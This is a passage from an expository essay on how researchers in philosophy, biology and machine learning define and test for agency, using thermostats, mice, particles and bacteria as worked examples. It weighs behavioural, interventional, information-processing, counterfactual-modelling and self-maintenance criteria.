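The comparison uses likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to what the system actually did. Orseau and colleagues average the likelihood over a whole family of goals u and a whole family of devices d, each with a prior weight w that expresses how plausible it was beforehand:

M(agent) = Σ w_u P(outputs | inputs, goal u)

M(device) = Σ w_d P(outputs | inputs, device d)

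If the two families start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / [M(agent) + M(device)]

The agent models describe a system that chooses a best action most of the time and otherwise makes a mistake. The mistake rate can take any value, so a system that makes many mistakes can still be classified as an agent.

### A particle that follows a light

A case with three models illustrates this method. A particle can step left or right. A light shines on its right, and it steps towards the light 10 times out of 10. It may be pursuing the light, it may have a reflex that moves it up the brightness gradient, or it may always move right. Suppose that each model gives a probability of 0.9 to the step it predicts and 0.1 to the other. All three models then give the ten steps a likelihood of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. An experimenter next moves the light to the particle's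 left, and the particle steps towards it 10 times out of 10.

| Model | Likelihood after 10 steps | Likelihood after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the light | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Reflex up the gradient | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Always moves right | 0.35 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The last model was wrong ten times, so its likelihood is 0.9¹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰. Moving the light made its likelihood about 3.5 billion times smaller than that of either of the other two models. Ten more steps with the light in its old place would have left all three likelihoods equal.

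The other two models, the reflex and the pursuit, predict the same step every time, so more steps would not separate them. Because their likelihoods are equal, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. Only their prior weights can favour one over the other. A common choice favours simplicity by giving a model that takes ℓ bits to write down a weight of 2^(−ℓ). If the reflex takes three bits fewer than the pursuit, it is eight times as probable. But these lengths depend on the language used to write the models. Switching from a language of sensor and motor terms to one with a short word for "pursue" would shift the advantage from the reflex to the pursuit.

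Orseau and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. If the prior depends only on length, one can describe any agent as a device by including a general program that works out the best actions for a goal. The agent description can then be shorter by at most the length of that program. A prior that also penalises computing time weakens this effect, but it doesn't count the time agent models take to work out their best actions, so it may classify almost everything as an agent. To correct for this, the researchers suggest doubling the length penalty on goals. This is reasonable, but whoever sets the penalties then partly decides which systems count as agents.

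Putting a pane of glass in front of the light could still separate the two models. A particle pursuing the light would look for a way around the glass, while one with a simple reflex would press against it. If the particle went around, the reflex model would need an extra rule for obstacles, but the description "pursues the light" would not get any longer. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, looks for this kind of unity in animals. An animal seeks food in many ways, set off by different sensations. He does not think physiology would reveal anything that these ways share with each other but not with the rest of the animal's behaviour, so it is the goal that unites them. By that standard, the particle's behaviour gives no reason yet to attribute a goal to it, since one reflex accounts for everything it did.

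### Balloons in a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In each agent model, the triangle knows the whole map and aims for one of the balloons. In each device model, it responds only to its own last move and whatever is in the cell directly ahead. That gives 24 situations with four possible responses each, and so more than 10¹⁴ devices. They chose the triangle's path themselves and scored both kinds of model by the negative natural logarithm of the likelihood, so a lower score is better and a one-point difference is a factor of about 2.7 in likelihood.

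| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight path was about 940 times more likely under the agent models than under the device models. The roundabout path was also classified as an agent's, because that balloon was so hard to reach that getting there at all was good evidence of agency. In the fifth case, the researchers used agent models that can change their goal on the way. With fixed goals, the agent score was 92.14, and the path would have been classified as a device's.

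The method gave a 92% probability that the random path came from a device. However, a model that gave each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than both the agent and device models. Because the method allows no third option, the 92% means only that the device models fit the path slightly less badly than the agent models did.

The choice of families also affects the other results. The path along the walls might suggest an agent that wants to avoid walls, but that was not one of the four available goals. None of the devices could detect a balloon from a distance. A device with that ability might have matched the agent on the straight path, just as the reflex matched the pursuit of the light.

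### Measuring goals against chance

A later measure dispenses with devices and compares goal-directed behaviour with random behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call it maximum entropy goal-directedness. For each level of success at a goal, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the model assumes as little as possible beyond the goal itself. They then use whichever level best predicts the system. For a single decision the measure is

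MEG = max E[ln p(d) − ln(1/n)]

where p(d) is the probability that the model gives to the decision d, n is the number of options, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese lies on one side or the other with equal chance. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best model has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because the score measures consistency in either direction. A system always scores zero for a goal it cannot influence.

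MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff. When they enlarged the target area, the best possible behaviour scored lower for the goal of reaching it, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying.

The measure cannot distinguish pursuit of a goal from reflex, because two systems that behave identically in the same setting get the same score. The score also depends heavily on which variables the researcher considers. For example, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, since its goal can be defined as doing whatever it does, much as the lectern can be said to "want" to stay where it is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence provided by a particular set of variables, and think that looking inside a system could have advantages.

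### When biologists gain from talking about goals

In biology, too, a description in terms of goals is often the shorter one. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) separates the question of whether such a description is useful from whether the thing described is even a candidate for having goals.

A step-by-step explanation of the heart would fill a book covering muscle, nerves and the flow of blood through elastic vessels, but it is often enough to know that the heart is for pumping blood. Dennett calls this the design stance. Evolutionary biologists also use something like his intentional stance when they treat a gene variant as an agent trying to maximise its number of copies. Such descriptions are useful even when the details are still unknown, because a biologist who supposes that a structure serves some purpose can work out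 what else should be true of it and test that.

To find candidates for agency, Bourrat and Barron imagine moving a thing to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it would maintain itself and reproduce. Most organisms would, and so would many single cells. A honeybee colony would too, since beekeepers routinely move whole hives. A heart would fail unless a surgeon reconnected it, and a human gene generally gets copied only in its proper place in the genome.

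It is useful to describe the heart and the gene as having goals, although neither is a candidate for having them. If Bourrat and Barron are right, a useful description of this kind is not enough for agency. Anyone who thinks agency is just predictability from the intentional stance would have to accept the gene as some kind of agent or show that the stance predicts genes too poorly.

Goal descriptions leave out the mechanism, and so they also leave out the conditions under which they stop being true. A heart, for example, no longer serves any purpose outside a body. The omission can also mislead. Biologists once described worker bees as servants who reared the queen's young for her, which hid the fact that the workers collectively control the queen. People may also come to take an as-if description literally.

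Bourrat and Barron's account also has gaps. They say which systems are candidates for agency but decline to decide which of them really have goals. They consider only survival and reproduction, so a chess program's pursuit of checkmate falls outside their test. The result can also depend on a system's environment. Some stretches of DNA copy themselves around the genome only if other stretches supply the necessary proteins, so they are candidates in some cells but not others. Bourrat and Barron concede that the choice of relevant environment is somewhat arbitrary.

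### Whether agency depends on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can avoid such choices. They work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, and they start from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency, with the condition about norms divided into two. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to that goal.
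2. The boundary depends on a choice. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around the whole neural network or around its last few layers, and this can change which behaviour counts as best for it.
3. Whether the system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables one includes. In some cases, one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another does not.
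4. Whether it has a goal depends on what counts as a meaningful goal, because some goal fits any behaviour whatever. A broken thermostat that always gives the output "20 degrees" could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. If every outcome is worth zero, then every action is as good as any other, so all behaviour is perfectly rational. Ruling out such goals takes a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness.
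5. Whether it adapts depends on which changes count. A working thermostat responds to the temperature, but it also follows one fixed rule that never changes.
6. A frame is a set of these four choices. Whether a system has agency therefore depends on the frame.

The fourth step is the strongest, and the lectern and the particle both illustrate it. But it concerns what behaviour can establish, and someone who looks for goals inside the system, for instance with causal tests of adaptation, may have more evidence. The third step is the most cautious because it covers only some cases, so the argument allows that some systems, possibly including people and rocks, have the same status in every reasonable frame.

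An obvious objection is that this makes agency a property of the observer. If a thermostat is an agent in one frame and not in another, and nothing favours either frame, then calling it an agent only describes the observer's choices. Abel and colleagues invite the objection by calling those choices arbitrary. Treating agency this way also conflicts with their starting definition, which requires an agent to act by its own norms, because an observer cannot give a system its own norms by choosing a frame.

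One can reply that velocity also depends on a frame of reference and is still objective. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second relative to a train travelling at 30, the passenger is moving at 31 metres per second relative to the ground. Both of the passenger's speeds are correct, and an observer in either frame could measure wrongly. Similarly, once someone has fixed the models and prior weights for the particle, the probability that it is pursuing the light follows by arithmetic.

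The reply shows that a thing can be relative without being subjective. But anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one velocity into the other, and nobody has yet found a rule for converting agency between frames. Abel and colleagues leave the exact definition of a frame, and the principles for choosing one, to future work. The philosopher Donald Davidson made a similar reply about beliefs, comparing two interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett thought the comparison flawed, because the two scales never give conflicting predictions, whereas two good interpretations of the same person sometimes do.

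Some of the choices, such as how much change counts as adaptation, also resemble deciding how tall a person must be to count as tall, and have little in common with choosing a frame of reference in physics. Two people can agree that a man is 180 centimetres tall and disagree about whether that counts as tall. They can likewise agree about everything a thermostat does and why, and disagree only about whether to call it an agent. In that case the objective facts are what causes the thermostat's behaviour and how flexible it is, and "agent" is a loose summary of them.

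A good rule for choosing frames would strengthen the comparison with velocity. Dennett's view suggests that the rule could be to prefer whichever frame predicts best. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test for patterns in general: a short program should be able to translate the physical system into the pattern. This would exclude a scheme that found a chess game in the movement of clouds, since the translation would have to contain most of the game. It would probably not decide between pursuit and reflex in the particle, because both are short readings of the same twenty steps.

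## Tests that look inside the system

An experimenter could learn more about the particle that follows a light by rewiring its motor so that every attempted step to the left carries it to the right. A particle with a simple reflex would then keep moving away from the light, while one pursuing the light should eventually reverse its steps to compensate.

Rewiring the motor is an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a system or its surroundings, made to see what else changes. Some recent criteria for agency rely on interventions, or on other evidence about how a system produces its behaviour.

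### Systems that respond to the effects of their actions

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents roughly as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. The likelihood comparison of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does, so Kenton and colleagues argue that it could mistake the rock's lucky fit for a goal.

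Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

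The second term covers the cases in which the mouse slips to the left and the cheese is there. Choosing left gives a chance of only 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese should go right. If a researcher usually puts the cheese on the left instead (q = 0.1), the two chances swap and the mouse should go left. It should also go left if only the ice changes, making the mouse slip three times out of four (p = 0.25). In general, the chance of getting cheese by choosing right minus the chance by choosing left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). This is positive after both changes, so the mouse should go right again.

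An ordinary causal graph of this situation has three variables. The mouse's choice D affects its position X, which affects whether it gets the cheese, U. Kenton and colleagues give each variable a "mechanism variable", which describes how that variable is determined. The mechanism for D is the mouse's policy, for X the slipperiness p, and for U the cheese probability q. Physical mechanisms are usually independent, so changing the slipperiness does not change the cheese probability. But the mouse's policy depends on both p and q, so the graph needs arrows from these two mechanisms to the policy.

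The mouse can adapt only if it can find out what has changed. The researchers therefore imagine putting it in the same grid many times, changing p or q for all the rounds, and recording its policy once it has stopped learning. Pushing the mouse left in a single round would be a different kind of intervention, because the mouse could not adapt to it.

The procedure for finding agents then runs as follows:

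1. Hold all the variables fixed except two, change one of these and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Do this for every pair, in both directions.
2. For each arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V, stop W from affecting anything else. If V's mechanism no longer responds, W mattered only as a means to something further on.
3. Now restore W's effects and stop V from affecting anything else. If V's mechanism still responds, it was not responding for the sake of V's effects.
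4. If the arrow passes both checks, mark V as a decision and W as a goal. Decisions and goals that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's policy passes. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, and the mouse would have no reason to respond to the cheese's location if its choice didn't affect its own position. The arrow from the ice fails at step 2. If the mouse's position didn't affect whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to the ice, so its position is only a means to the cheese. The procedure therefore finds one decision, D, and one goal, U.

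Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the correct result under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best available action, which is hard for a real mouse to meet. Another is that only decisions have arrows that pass both checks. Anyone who doubts that passing the checks is enough for agency will also doubt this assumption, so the proof cannot settle whether it is enough.

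### The thermostat and its designers

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat by imagining that somebody changes the heater so that it cools. When the room falls below 20 degrees, the thermostat switches the device on and keeps it on as the room gets colder. The sensor registers the falling temperature, but nothing in the thermostat can use this to change the policy, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent by the same definition.

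The result depends on where one draws the system's boundary, and comparing the two outcomes shows where the adaptation takes place. Here the designers do all the adapting, so including them adds agents to the system but doesn't make the thermostat an agent. The rock would pass in the same way if a plumber had picked it to fit the pipe, because the plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe.

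Kenton and colleagues give more weight to the larger system. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. A commenter on their online forum summary, also titled *Discovering Agents*, objects that most readers think of agents as physical systems and would find a device plus the process of its creation a strange sort of agent.

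The choice of variables can change which agents the procedure finds, even when nobody mentions designers. One common kind of learning program has a part that chooses actions and a part that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The procedure finds two agents with different goals if the graph has separate variables for the two parts, but a single agent whose goal is the reward if the variables are coarser.

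If a variable is left out of the graph, the procedure can also label something a decision when it decides nothing. Kenton and colleagues consider a graph with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer, and the correctness of its readings. The procedure marks the blueprint as the decision and correctness as the goal. If the blueprint is left out, it marks the thermometer as the decision. The researchers find this reasonable, because somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer. But then the label shows only where a decision's effects enter the graph, and the agent may be somewhere else. They accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame, much as Abel and colleagues argue about agency in general.

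A slightly better thermostat would pass the test without its designers. Suppose that once a day it runs the heater for ten minutes, turns it off for ten minutes and compares the temperatures. If the heater cools the room, the thermostat reverses its policy. If the heater makes no difference, it keeps the policy unchanged. This thermostat passes both checks when the variables are the heater's setting and the room temperature, though few people would call it an agent.

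Kenton and colleagues could reply that they never set out to capture agency in a demanding sense. They offer adaptation as a test of whether a system is trying to influence something or influences it only incidentally, and the self-testing thermostat does adjust its behaviour because of how its actions affect the temperature. One could also add conditions about freedom and influence. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later post on the same approach, treats both as matters of degree and points out that a thermostat can choose only the heater's output. On that view, the self-testing thermostat might be an agent, but one with hardly any freedom.

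Some bacteria probably fail the test, though many biologists would call them agents. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) describes how *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when its surroundings get warmer, because warmth usually comes before a loss of oxygen. If researchers reverse this relationship, a population of bacteria can evolve a weaker response over generations. But a single cell that kept the old response would be like the thermostat with the altered heater.

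A defender can draw the boundary around the whole evolving population, as Kenton and colleagues draw it around the designers, but this would not satisfy somebody who thinks that the single cell is the agent. The defender can instead accept that the cell is not an agent in this respect, and look for other behaviour of the cell that changes when the effects of that behaviour change.

The commenter on *Discovering Agents* objects more generally that no clear line separates mechanisms from ordinary variables. The mouse learns slowly, so its policy can be treated as fixed within each round, but a person who burns a hand under a tap marked "cold" becomes cautious at once. It is unclear whether this caution is a new policy or the old policy applied to new information.

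### Three classes of information processing

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2025), Kagan, Earp and colleagues look at how a system transforms its input. They think behaviour is a poor guide to agency, since even the best poker player can lose through bad luck. They want a criterion that applies equally to any substrate, the physical material a process runs in, such as silicon chips or living neurons.

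They sort systems into three classes. Write I for the input, R for the response and ε for random noise. A Class I system scales its input and has no memory:

R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

The factor α may change over time, but not because of the input. Anyone who knows α can work out the input from the response, apart from the noise. A Rube Goldberg machine, which performs a simple task through a long chain of steps, belongs in this category because one could trace the steps backwards.

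A Class II system applies a transformation T that changes the input in a way nobody can reverse, and that may also depend on traces of earlier input. The transformation itself stays the same:

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

In a Class III system the transformation also changes, by a rule G that takes the system's own last response into account:

R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t

T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

Kagan and colleagues claim that only Class III systems can be agents, but they do not claim that all Class III systems are agents.

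### One thermostat in two classes

Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II. This is puzzling, because "bang-bang" is engineers' slang for on/off control, and the paper does not explain the difference. Even the simplest thermostat does not fit the definition of Class I, because its input is not recoverable. If the heating is on, the room is below 20 degrees, but it could be at 19 or at 5. The thermostat should therefore be in Class II.

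Perhaps the difference is memory. Many thermostats have two thresholds. One might switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so at 20 degrees the heating could be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last. The "bang-bang" thermostat may also include the room, since the paper lists it among feedback control systems. The room stores heat, so its temperature depends on earlier switching. In that case the thermostat's class would depend on where one draws the boundary of the system.

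Other examples in the paper suggest that memory determines which class a system belongs to. Kagan and colleagues put the low-pass filter, a circuit that smooths out rapid changes in a voltage, in Class II. They do so even though, in the filter's simplest form, with a resistance r and a capacitance c, one can recover the input from the output V as V + rc dV/dt.

| Device | Does earlier input matter? | Is the input recoverable? | Class in the paper |
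|---|---|---|---|
| Resistor | No | Yes | I |
| Thermostat with one threshold | No | No | I |
| Low-pass filter | Yes | Yes | II |
| Thermostat with two thresholds | Yes | No | II, if this is what "bang-bang" means |

Memory and loss of information are thus separate properties, although the definitions combine them. This barely affects the claim about agency, because none of the four devices reaches Class III. But it means the first two classes are not successive steps on a single scale.

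### What the simulations measure

Kagan and colleagues simulated one device from each class. Their thermostat multiplies its input by one of two constants and switches between them on a fixed timetable. A real thermostat switches in response to temperature, so the simulation leaves out what makes a thermostat useful. The simulated device is more like an amplifier with a timer that turns the volume up and down.

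The Class II device is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. An internal quantity η carries this memory. Voltage pushes η up or down, and η fades when there is no voltage. The device's response therefore depends on the recent past, but its governing equations stay the same.

For Class III, the researchers added a mechanism modelled on the way biological receptors adjust their sensitivity. The adapted memristor receives the voltage

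V(t) = A(t) u(t) + b(t)

where u is the outside signal. The amplification A and the offset b change slowly, according to running averages of the device's past activity. For the offset,

db/dt = γ(η* − η̄)

where η̄ is the recent average of η, η* is a target value and γ sets the speed. When the average is below the target, the offset rises. So the part that gets this device into Class III is itself rather like a thermostat, since it pushes an internal quantity towards a value that the designers chose.

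To compare the devices, Kagan and colleagues fed them a signal that jumps back and forth between positive and negative, and measured how long the output took to change sign after the input did. For the k-th change of sign, the lag is

lag_k = t_k(output) − t_k(input)

The simulated thermostat had no lag. The plain memristor had a small, constant lag, while the receptor-like memristor's lag grew steadily. On a graph of output against input, the plain memristor retraced the same loop, while the receptor-like memristor's loop gradually shifted.

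A growing lag shows that the relation between input and output is changing, but not why. A component might also slow down because it is warming up or wearing out, and an adaptive device could have a constant lag once it has adapted to a steady signal. The researchers do not claim to measure adaptivity precisely. A stronger test would be to give identical devices different signals for a while, then the same signal, and check whether their later behaviour depends on the earlier signals as the adaptation rule predicts.

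The line between Class II and Class III also depends on what one counts as part of the transformation. The equations for how A and b change are fixed, so if one treated A and b as further internal quantities, like η, the receptor-like memristor would be a Class II device with more memory. Kagan and colleagues put recurrent neural networks, which feed some of their activity back into themselves, in Class III. But after training, the connections usually stay fixed and only the activity changes, as η does in the plain memristor. The classification of language models is uncertain for the same reason.

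This resembles the difficulty about policies in the work of Kenton and colleagues. One could reply that the transformation is whatever changes slowly and memory is whatever changes quickly. That convention is sensible, but somebody has to choose the cutoff. Kagan and colleagues deny that agency depends on a frame of reference, because it would then not be an objective feature of the system, but their own classes seem to need a frame too, at least in borderline cases.

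The receptor-like memristor is in Class III, though few people would call a single electrical component an agent. Kagan and colleagues claim only a necessary condition for agency, so this example does not refute them. But they also write that adaptivity "can be regarded as a minimal expression of agency", which would make the memristor a minimal agent.

Cases that fail the condition but still look like agency are a bigger problem for it. A chess program with a fixed way of choosing moves never reaches Class III, but many people would say it acts in order to win. Kagan and colleagues can answer that people who say this are inferring agency from performance, which is the mistake they warn against. They also suggest that some human behaviour belongs in Class II. Certain people with damage to the visual cortex can respond to objects they are not aware of seeing, and they report no sense of agency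 when they do so. But a sense of agency is not the same as agency, and people also do many ordinary things, such as changing gear, without noticing.

A thought experiment gives a reason to doubt that Class III is necessary. Suppose that a drug prevented every lasting change in a woman's brain for one minute, but left her able to see, think and move. She could still fetch a glass of water because she was thirsty. A defender of Class III might say that she keeps the capacity to adapt while the drug blocks it, just as a French speaker keeps the capacity to speak French while asleep. This would explain why she is an agent and the chess program is not, but not what her blocked capacity contributes to fetching the water.

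### Modelling actions not taken

In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) argues that the defining property of agency is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, including actions one never takes. The woman who fetches the water, for example, presumably has some idea of what would happen if she stayed in her chair. Davoody Beni calls this defining property "super-explanatory", which means roughly that it explains the other features agents have in common. A functional kind groups things by what they do, not what they are made of, so the definition covers artificial systems as well as natural ones.

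Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, had already developed this criterion with the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes living things and other self-organising systems as reducing surprise. For an observation o and a model m, the free energy is

F = −log P(o | m) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o, m)]

The first term is the surprise, which is higher when the observation is less probable under the model. The second term measures how far Q(s), the system's estimate of the observation's hidden causes s, is from the estimate that the model and the observation support. This term is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise, and a system that reduces F lowers the upper limit on its surprise.

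Even a cooling cup of tea can be described as reducing free energy. But some systems also reduce expected free energy, which depends on what would happen after each possible action. It equals how bad an action's outcome is expected to be, minus the information the action should provide. A person with very hot tea can drink it, add cold milk or take a careful sip. Drinking it might scald her, but she could learn from a sip how hot it is. How fast the tea cools depends only on how much warmer it is than the room, so we can describe its cooling without comparing possible futures.

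Beni and Friston distinguish people and other animals that anticipate the results of their actions from the weather, evolution and single cells. An ordinary thermostat also fails this criterion because it only corrects a difference between the actual and desired temperature.

Again, a better thermostat would pass, such as one that calculates every ten minutes how warm the room would be in an hour with the heating on and with it off, then picks the option that comes closer to 20 degrees. It models the outcome of an action it does not take. Few people would call it an agent, but Davoody Beni can reply that the definition is deliberately inclusive. The thermostat has a very simple version of something people have in a far richer form.

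The three criteria give different results for the three thermostats:

| Thermostat | Changes its policy if the heater cools | In Class III | Models actions not taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | No | No |
| Self-testing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forecasting | Only if someone corrects its model | No | Yes |

The self-testing thermostat learns from its past results and needs no model to predict what its actions would do. Kagan and colleagues write that a thermostat stays in Class I even if it adjusts its own threshold, but this one changes its policy because of its own past results, as their definition of Class III requires. The forecasting thermostat plans with a model it never updates. If the heater began cooling the room, the thermostat would keep predicting warmth until an engineer corrected the model. That correction could count as informing the thermostat, as one might tell a person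 about the heater, or as rebuilding it. Kenton and colleagues' definition does not settle which, because it requires only that an agent would adapt if it were aware of the change.

A bacterium that swims towards food fails the criterion if it has no model of what would happen if it swam elsewhere. Barandiaran and colleagues nevertheless count it as an agent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beings incapable of intentional action seem capable of genuine agency. Beni and Friston can answer that they use "genuine" for want of a better word and do not insist that other kinds of goal-directedness are counterfeit. This answer is hard to reconcile with the later claim that such modelling is the essential property of agency, since anything that lacks that property would not be an agent.

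It can also be hard to tell whether a system contains such a model. *E. coli* prepares for a loss of oxygen, but it may do so without comparing courses of action, so anticipation alone is weak evidence. Horibe and Suzuki add that an observer can describe even a simple feedback system as making inferences from a model, although the model exists only in the observer's description. They mention Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines that appear to regulate their behaviour towards a goal without an internal model to guide it.

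The argument about the tea does not remove this worry. Beni and Friston say the cup needs no expectations because we can describe its cooling reliably without them. This argument relies on which description works best, and a test of inner structure should improve on that approach.

An engineer could test whether the forecasting thermostat uses a model to guide its choices. The engineer would find its stored figure for how quickly the heater warms the room and change it, while leaving the heater and the room alone. If the thermostat then made different choices, the figure was part of a model that guided them. To do the same with an animal, researchers would first have to identify which brain activity represents the outcomes of actions it does not take.

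## Persistence and self-maintenance

None of the three thermostats needs to keep the room warm to stay intact. If the heating fails and the room freezes, they are undamaged and work again once somebody repairs the boiler. A bacterium, by contrast, soon falls apart if it stops feeding and repairing itself. According to one family of views, the bacterium is an agent because it acts to keep itself in existence, so its actions can go well or badly for it.

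Persistence alone cannot be the criterion for agency, since rocks outlast bacteria. Supporters of these views therefore add requirements. The difficulty is finding requirements that exclude flames and hurricanes, or else justifying counting them as agents.

### Rocks, flames and hurricanes

Barandiaran divides lasting things into two kinds. Conservative structures, such as rocks, crystals and planetary systems, stay as they are until something overcomes the chemical bonds or gravity holding their parts together. Dissipative structures, such as whirlpools and hurricanes, last only while energy and matter flow through them.

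The standard example of a dissipative structure is a layer of liquid heated from below. At first the liquid stays still and the heat passes through it. With more heat, small disturbances grow into rolling currents known as Bénard cells, which carry the heat upwards faster and vanish when the heating stops. The currents consist only of moving molecules, but they also keep those molecules moving in step.

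A candle flame persists actively, meaning that its own activity helps to keep it going. Its heat melts and vaporises wax, the vapour burns and gives off more heat, and the rising hot gas draws in fresh air. Requiring agents to persist actively excludes rocks but admits flames and hurricanes.

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, hold that a system has agency to the extent that larger structures inside it direct smaller ones. By this criterion, a hurricane has a little agency, because the rotation of the whole storm directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it. A rock has no such inner levels, and when it falls down a well, gravity directs it from outside. A dung beetle has many levels, since its brain directs smaller neural structures, which direct its muscles.

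On this view, outside guidance reduces a system's agency, a surprising consequence that Babcock and McShea accept. Dung beetles, for example, steer by polarised light from the sky. When experimenters blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer get away from a dung pile. The view implies that these lost beetles have more agency than beetles that use the light to escape.

Barandiaran does not count tornadoes as full agents because they cannot control any of the conditions on which they depend. When the weather changes, a tornado disappears.

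### Potter and Mitchell's eight criteria

Persistence is also one item on a longer list. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, ask whether a whole organism can cause anything, or whether the real causes are always its surroundings, its parts or its atoms. They propose eight criteria that would together make the whole system a cause:

1. **Thermodynamic autonomy:** a physical boundary separates the system from its surroundings, and the system works to stay different from them.
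2. **Persistence:** it lasts long enough to have effects.
3. **Endogenous activity:** some of its activity starts from within.
4. **Holistic integration:** its parts influence one another so much that no single part determines what it does.
5. **Low-level indeterminacy:** the state of its smallest parts does not completely fix what happens next.
6. **Multiple realisability:** different arrangements of its small parts can have the same effect, so the effect depends on the larger pattern.
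7. **Historicity:** its past, including natural selection, explains why it responds to signals as it does.
8. **Agent-level normativity:** things can be good or bad for the system as a whole.

The first criterion is whether a system does work to stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings. A cup of tea at room temperature is in equilibrium with the room, because no temperature difference remains to drive change. A hot cup is out of equilibrium but does no work to stay hot. A cell does work to keep its contents different from its surroundings, and its membrane shields it from much of what happens outside.

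The membrane also lets the cell respond to information. A receptor molecule spans the membrane, and when a chemical binds to its outer end, the receptor changes shape and affects the chemistry inside. The chemical stays outside, and the cell's response depends partly on its current state. A flame or a hurricane has no barrier of this kind, which is another reason not to count them as agents.

In Potter and Mitchell's account, persistence involves more than duration. A rock lasts because it is hard and chemically inactive, whereas an organism lasts as a pattern of processes while constantly replacing its atoms. The organism must find energy to maintain this pattern, so it cannot shut itself off from its surroundings.

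Endogenous activity is activity that a system generates itself, and that its surroundings influence but do not fully determine. Potter and Mitchell point to nerve circuits that spontaneously produce the rhythms of walking, swimming and flying. People cut off from sights and sounds sometimes hallucinate. In brain scans, a task typically raises activity in the relevant areas by only 1–2% above the background level.

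Barandiaran also points out that a whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule, yet it can set millions of people travelling because they supply the energy themselves. But a mousetrap also releases far more energy than the touch that sets it off, and a wound-up clock ticks without any prompting. Endogenous activity is therefore a weak criterion by itself, and Potter and Mitchell rely on all eight criteria together.

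The fourth criterion distinguishes a bacterium from a clock more clearly. A bacterium's swimming depends on its metabolic state as well as on the signals its receptors send to its motor, so the same chemical outside the cell can lead to different behaviour. Textbooks describe the pathway from receptors to motor as if it worked alone. The sixth criterion applies best to brains. A neuron often fires if enough signals reach it within a short time, whatever their exact timing, so many patterns of input have the same result.

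The fifth criterion is the most doubtful because it would mean that a fully deterministic world could contain no agents. Babcock and McShea argue that agency depends on control, which is compatible with determinism. In a deterministic world, a person throwing dice would determine how they land but would not control it. If she could control how they land, she would be an agent with respect to the result, however predictable her decisions were.

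Potter and Mitchell call each of their eight criteria necessary but treat them all as matters of degree. They do not say how much of each is enough, so the list is better for comparing systems than for separating agents from imitations. They also say that agents need not be alive.

### Precariousness and organisational closure

A system is precarious if it falls apart unless it keeps working to stay together. A cell is precarious at ordinary temperatures because its proteins and membrane decay, and it dies unless it keeps replacing them. Bacteria can survive for years in a laboratory freezer without this work because freezing stops the decay as well as the repair.

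A flame is precarious too, but it differs from a cell most clearly in lacking organisational closure. In a system with closure, the processes produce or repair the parts that channel them. Biologists call such parts constraints. A constraint directs a process while staying roughly unchanged, as a riverbank directs water.

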